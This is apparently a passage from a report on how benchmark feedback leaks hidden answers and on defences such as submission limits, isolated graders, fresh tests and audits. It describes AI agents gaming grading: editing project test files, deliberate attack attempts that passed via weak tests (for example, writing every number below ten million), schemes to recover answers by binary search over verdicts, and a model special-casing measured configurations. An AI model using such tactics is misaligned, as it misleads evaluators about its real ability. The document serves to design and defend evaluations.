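These calculations assume that each contestant works alone. A contestant with four accounts gets 1,200 verdicts, which is enough to recover all 1,000 labels one at a time when the pass mark is 500. Four honest contestants who post their submissions and results on a forum give their readers the same information. The LANL team opened no extra accounts and got 261 of its 353 scores from such posts.

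In a large contest, no useful submission limit can keep the total information in the feedback below the size of the answer key. If 1,000 contestants each get one pass/fail verdict, those verdicts could together carry 1,000 bits. A submission limit therefore slows individuals down but can't guarantee secrecy if people pool what they learn.

A submission limit also depends on knowing who is submitting. Cioppa and colleagues note that three open-source competition platforms, CodaLab, Codabench and EvalAI, let organisers set submission quotas. They add that organisers always limit submissions for each correctly identified participant, which assumes the identification works.

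When the participants are AI agents, the organiser controls the accounts but has to put the submission limit where the agent can't change it. The benchmark in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) allows three submissions to the hidden tests, and the testing program enforces this limit rather than the software that connects the agent to it. Agents can also run their programs on their own inputs, so they don't have to use a submission to find an ordinary crash.

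### The Baidu team's ImageNet submissions

The best-known breach of a submission limit occurred in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The rule on the contest's test server was "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week." In May 2015 the organizers announced that one group had evaded the limit by creating several accounts, and promised to monitor the server more closely (ImageNet, 2015).

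Two weeks later, ImageNet (2015) identified the group as a team from the Chinese search company Baidu. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, including more than 40 in five days in March. A limit of two submissions a week would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

ImageNet's organizers explained that a team could use the extra submissions to test many similar models and report the one that happened to score best, or to learn from the test results which methods to develop further. Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015).

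Picking the luckiest model probably doesn't explain the whole lead over Google, which was about 0.22 percentage points, or 220 of the 100,000 test images. Among 200 unrelated, equally good models, the best-scoring one would beat its true error rate by about 0.18 points through luck. The best of 48 would beat it by about 0.15, so the extra submissions would have added only about 0.03. Similar models would gain even less, because they make many of the same mistakes. Using the scores to guide development could have helped more, but the number of submissions doesn't show by how much.

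ImageNet told Baidu's team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked it not to submit anything for 12 months. BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test* reported this as a disqualification and a ban. Baidu held an inquiry, concluded that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the submission limit, and dismissed the leader.

Ren Wu, who headed the team, denied cheating. Wu told AIwire that "you" in the rule meant each person, so the paper's five authors could make about 260 submissions between them. Wu admitted that the team had twice made more than ten in a week, which broke the rule even on this reading. Wu's reading also doesn't explain why five people would need 30 accounts. A limit stated per team would have prevented the argument over what "you" meant.

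### Marmoset's release tests

Graders can also limit feedback for reasons unrelated to secrecy. *Experiences with Marmoset*, by Spacco, Padua-Perez and colleagues, describes a system that the University of Maryland introduced in 2004 for its programming courses. Marmoset runs four kinds of test on a student's program. Students see the results of their own tests and the public tests immediately. They can ask for limited results from the confidential *release tests* before the deadline, but learn nothing about the *secret tests* until after it.

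A student can use the release tests only after a submission passes every public test. Marmoset then reports how many release tests the submission failed and names the first two. In a poker project, a student might learn that the program failed four tests, beginning with "testFullHouse" and "testFourOfAKind". These names show which rules to look at again, but not the cards in the test or the expected result. With 20 release tests in a fixed order, there are 1,351 possible replies, so each carries at most 10.4 bits, compared with up to 20 bits for a full list of passes and failures.

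Each request uses one of three tokens, which returns 24 hours later. A student who starts using them two weeks before the deadline can make about 42 requests, while one who waits until the last day gets three. Spacco and colleagues wanted students to start early, and to think about their code and test it themselves before using a token. They present the limit as a way to improve work habits, not to keep the tests secret.

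They surveyed 70 students, who answered on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Question | Positive (4 or 5) | Neutral (3) | Negative (1 or 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 53 | 12 | 5 |
| Preferred release tests to testing after the deadline | 53 | 9 | 8 |
| Made good use of the feedback | 47 | 6 | 17 |
| Started earlier because of release tests | 49 | 8 | 13 |
| Felt more relaxed and confident | 24 | 20 | 26 |
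| Kept working after passing all release tests | 42 | 10 | 17 |

One student didn't answer the last question, which was about projects with secret tests. The survey records what students thought, so it can't show that Marmoset changed their habits or improved their programs. Spacco and colleagues thought it would be ethically difficult to deny some students the system for a controlled study. They suspect that confidence was mixed because some students failed a release test and couldn't work out why, which is a direct drawback of restricting the feedback.

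Marmoset also changed how instructors wrote assignments. One instructor said that specifications no longer had to cover every detail, because students could check their interpretation against the release tests. Instructors disagreed about whether this was a good idea. Some requirements then exist only in the tests, so a student who runs out of tokens is missing part of the assignment.

Small changes to the token rule matter more than they seem to. University of Waterloo's *Marmoset* describes a 2018 course in which students also had three tokens, but only one came back every 12 hours. This allows about 31 requests in two weeks, compared with 42 at Maryland, even though Maryland's wait is 24 hours. The Waterloo instructions also told students not to guess what a failed test contained or discuss it on the course forum, which limits shared findings only if students obey.

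### A pass-or-fail check for coding agents

In the BackendForge experiment, each call to the hidden tests told the agent only that its code had passed or which stage had failed, which is even less detail than Marmoset gives students. With these calls, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 7 of 56 tasks instead of 2, and *BackendForge* reports that the 7 included the original 2. If the calls made no difference, the results of the five tasks that changed would all change in the same direction about one time in 16, so the evidence for an improvement is fairly weak.

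The tests that gave the feedback also decided the final result, but the gain is unlikely to come from hard-coding leaked answers. The agent never saw a test's request or expected response. Each call returned either a pass or one of three kinds of failure, which is two bits of information. The benchmark has 7,890 tests, about 141 per task, and a program must pass all the tests for its task. Even ten calls would give the agent only 20 bits, far too few to encode the answers to 141 tests.

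A milder form of leakage can occur when the specification leaves a detail unclear, because an agent can try one reading after another until the tests pass. It can also stop at a version that passes by luck. BackendForge reduces the first risk by using a second AI model to reject tests that the specification doesn't support.

The simplest explanation is that the agent kept looking for faults after a "fail" when it would otherwise have stopped. This is useful debugging, but it has limits. On one task, the agent received nine failures, wrote that it had done everything it could think of, and submitted the program even though it had calls left.

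An experimenter could distinguish leakage from debugging by scoring the finished programs on a second set of tests, based on the same specification but never used for feedback. If the extra five programs also passed these tests, the agent had fixed real faults.

A further comparison with a no-verdict condition would show whether the verdict mattered, because asking an agent to check its work again may help by itself. Deng and colleagues include such a control in their experiments on contest problems, telling the model only that its last program may or may not pass and asking for a better one. In another condition, they also give the official judge's verdict, the number of the failing test and the score.

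### What honest agents lose without feedback

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten coding agents on 73 software features, each of which grew over two to ten stages. The agents received a written specification for every stage but never learned whether their earlier work had passed the hidden tests.

The agents failed the tests for new behaviour at 1,304 stages. At 236 of these, the tests didn't run because they wouldn't compile with the agent's code. The agents caused 228 of the compilation failures, and 61.4% of those (about 140) came from mismatched interfaces. For example, the tests might call a function that the agent had left out, or pass a value of a type that the agent's function didn't accept.

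A compiler would normally report such a mistake at once. If the specification requires a function called "upload" and the agent names it "send_file", the error message would identify "upload" as missing. This would reveal nothing secret, since the name is already in the specification. Of the missing names in the study, 44.1% were in the current stage's specification and another 30.5% were in an earlier one.

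An unreported mistake can also damage later work. The agents passed the new tests at 70.2% of stages that followed a success, but at only 22.6% of those that followed a failure. The difference was almost as large when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage, so the difficulty of some features doesn't fully explain it. After a failed stage, the agents overlooked the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They noticed it at 50 stages and repaired it at 34 of those 50.

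Wang and colleagues didn't run the same tasks with feedback, so the study doesn't show how many failures a message would have prevented. Interface mismatches account for only about 11% of the 1,304 failures, and some of the programs probably had other faults. But the mismatches are easy to fix. An organiser could publish a small program that calls every required function and checks only that the code compiles, without using hidden inputs or expected values.

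Whether to give feedback at all depends on what the benchmark is for. Wang and colleagues and *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* both tested whether agents could find their own mistakes, so reporting those mistakes would have spoiled the measurement. If a benchmark is meant to show whether an agent can build a feature, an all-or-nothing score without feedback treats a misnamed function the same as a program that doesn't work.

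### Keeping the answers outside the test environment

Controlling the feedback is pointless if an agent can read the expected answers or forge the verdict. Houlamy and colleagues describe how SplitBench prevents both in four steps:

1. The agent works in its own environment. When it stops, SplitBench collects the files it changed.
2. SplitBench copies those files onto a clean copy of the project in a second environment, which has no network access.
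3. A trusted program called the Oracle sends in the test inputs. A small adapter runs the agent's code on them and returns the outputs.
4. The Oracle compares the outputs with the expected answers, which never enter either environment.

In the task about taking every second letter, the second environment receives the expression and returns a string, and the Oracle checks whether that string is "ace". The agent's code could take over the whole environment and return any string, but it would still have to produce the right one. Each test, or small group of tests, runs in a fresh copy of the environment, so the code can't leave anything behind for later tests.

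Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert 180 of the 202 tasks in two existing benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, at a median cost of about $10 per task. Most of the other 22 had a speed target or needed more than a set of files, such as a running service. SplitBench and the original graders gave the same verdict in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the project's test files or added its own. In five others, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes.

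The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them, and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result was partly guaranteed, because Houlamy and colleagues included a conversion only after it rejected the attacks written for it.

SplitBench's separate trial with an attacking agent is a better test. Claude Opus 5.5 tried twice to pass each of the 180 tasks without solving it, once knowing only SplitBench's general design and once also having the task's grading code. It never had the hidden answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. Of the completed attempts, SplitBench rejected 84% (117 of 139) when the model knew only the general design and 75% (126 of 168) when it also had the grading code.

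None of the 64 successful attempts used a flaw in SplitBench itself. Forty-seven exploited weak tests in the original benchmarks, 12 relied on answers that were already public, three faked the required program and two exploited mistakes in the conversion. One task, for example, asks for the number of tokens (pieces of text) in a dataset, but its test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file, so the attacker submitted a file containing every number below ten million.

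### Inference from an isolated grader

SplitBench doesn't return verdicts to the agent. If it returned each one and allowed another attempt, the token-counting task would leak its answer. The agent could use three submissions to find out how many digits the number has. It could then repeatedly list half of the remaining candidates, see whether the test passed, and discard the half that didn't contain the answer. Fewer than 30 verdicts would identify the exact number, which would also pass a stricter test that accepted only the right answer. The agent could do this without the Oracle disclosing its file or running any of the agent's code.

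Giving a separate verdict for each test would let an agent extract more of the hidden input than giving one overall pass or fail. On every test it can solve, the agent's code could choose a right or wrong answer to signal one bit of that input. With 100 such tests, each submission could reveal 100 bits instead of one.

A developer can still use test results that are withheld from its agent. If a company runs SplitBench on 50 versions of its agent and keeps the best, it is using test scores to choose a version, even though no agent received feedback. The number of times a developer can run the benchmark therefore needs a limit too.

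### Fresh tests for every query

Using new tests for every query would have stopped the Autoraider attack, and this is easy when a program can generate the tests. When people have to label the data, 300 submissions with 1,000 new items each would require 300,000 labels per contestant.

Fresh tests also make it harder to compare two versions of a model. If both versions are right about 90% of the time and the grader scores them on different sets of 1,000 items, chance typically moves the difference between their scores by about 1.3 percentage points. If the grader uses the same 1,000 items for both, and only one version is right on 40 of those items, chance typically moves the difference by about 0.6 points. A contestant would need over four times as many fresh items per version to detect an improvement as reliably as with shared items.

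Drawing a new sample from a fixed pool takes fewer resources but gives weaker protection. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) compared several defences against an attacker who made 8,000 queries to a test set of 200 items. With ordinary scores, the attacker's overfitting gap averaged 3.24, about twice the permitted 1.64, and exceeded the limit in all 20 runs. Scoring each query on a fresh subsample reduced the average to 1.37, which was within the limit but still substantial. Rounding and the Ladder both reduced it to zero. The rounding result applies only to this attack, and an attacker who searched for the points where the rounded score changes might have done better.

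### Final tests that give no feedback

Gallego's experiment shows what a final set of tests can catch. Three language models repeatedly rewrote programs for graphics processors to make them faster, using detailed results from each round. For every task, Gallego kept one configuration, such as a new input size, out of the search and ran it once at the end.

The models produced 53 programs that were at least 5% faster on the measured configurations, but 16 of them did not keep that gain on the final configuration. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 had written a special fast route for a setting that all the measured configurations shared. The program ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations and 10% slower on the final one. Gallego hadn't asked any model to exploit the measurements. Two of the 16 failures had a harmless explanation, because the original program already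 ran close to the hardware's limit on the final configuration.

The final tests must also be hard to predict. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally revealed the final configuration, and in four cases a model wrote a special route for it and passed. When Gallego removed those details and reran the tasks, all four routes disappeared. The same problem arises if the final configuration is one of a few standard options, since a model can prepare for each.

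Because a final set gives no feedback during the contest, contestants learn about serious faults too late to fix them. Luck also still affects the final scores. If 1,000 entries each had a true accuracy of 90%, the best would probably score about 93% on 1,000 final items. And if the organiser publishes the final scores and reuses the set the next year, those scores become feedback for contestants.

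### Audits of submission histories

An organiser can also search the grader's records for probes. Some probes are obvious, such as the LANL team's predictions of more than 180 million seconds, or a long series of submissions that each change one label. But a careful attacker can hide probes among small changes to a good model, and honest developers also test one change at a time.

Audits often come late. The Baidu team made its 40 submissions in five days in March 2015, but ImageNet didn't notice the irregularities until 14 May. ImageNet could still declare the results not comparable, but the team already had the feedback.

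An auditor has stronger evidence if the history is detailed enough to work out which labels the replies revealed. The auditor can then compare the final entry's accuracy on those items with its accuracy on similar items whose labels were not revealed. Much higher accuracy on the revealed items suggests that the contestant used the recovered labels, even if no individual submission looked suspicious.

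For coding agents, the records can include every command and every request to the model. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that people use these records to see how an agent reached its result. They advise against letting an automatic review change the verdict, because the agent writes much of the record and could mislead the reviewer.

### Comparing the defences

Each defence leaves at least one route open, so an organiser usually needs several:

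| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission limit | Attacks that need many replies | Extra accounts, shared findings and efficient probes | Fewer chances to find mistakes |
| Pass or fail only | Full recovery of a long key within a modest number of queries | Partial recovery, and keeping versions that pass by luck | Little help in locating a fault |
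| Rounding or noise | Reading a label from a very small change in score | Rounding edges, and averaging repeated replies | Small improvements become invisible |
| The Ladder | Combining many lucky submissions on a single score | Extra accounts, and benchmarks with many criteria | No new score unless a submission clearly improves |
| Uniform messages and reply times | Signals sent through crashes and delays | Signals sent through right and wrong answers | Slower replies and harder debugging |
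| Answers kept outside the test environment | Reading the answers and forging the verdict | Inference from repeated verdicts, and weak tests | Some tasks don't fit, such as those with speed targets |
| Fresh tests for every query | Combining replies to recover particular answers | Learning what all the tests have in common | Noisier comparisons, and high costs if people must label the data |
| Final tests without feedback | Credit for answers recovered from other tests | Luck, and final tests that contestants can predict | Faults come to light too late to repair |
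| Audits of submission histories | Obvious probing and some use of extra accounts | Probes that look like ordinary changes | Delays and the risk of false accusations |
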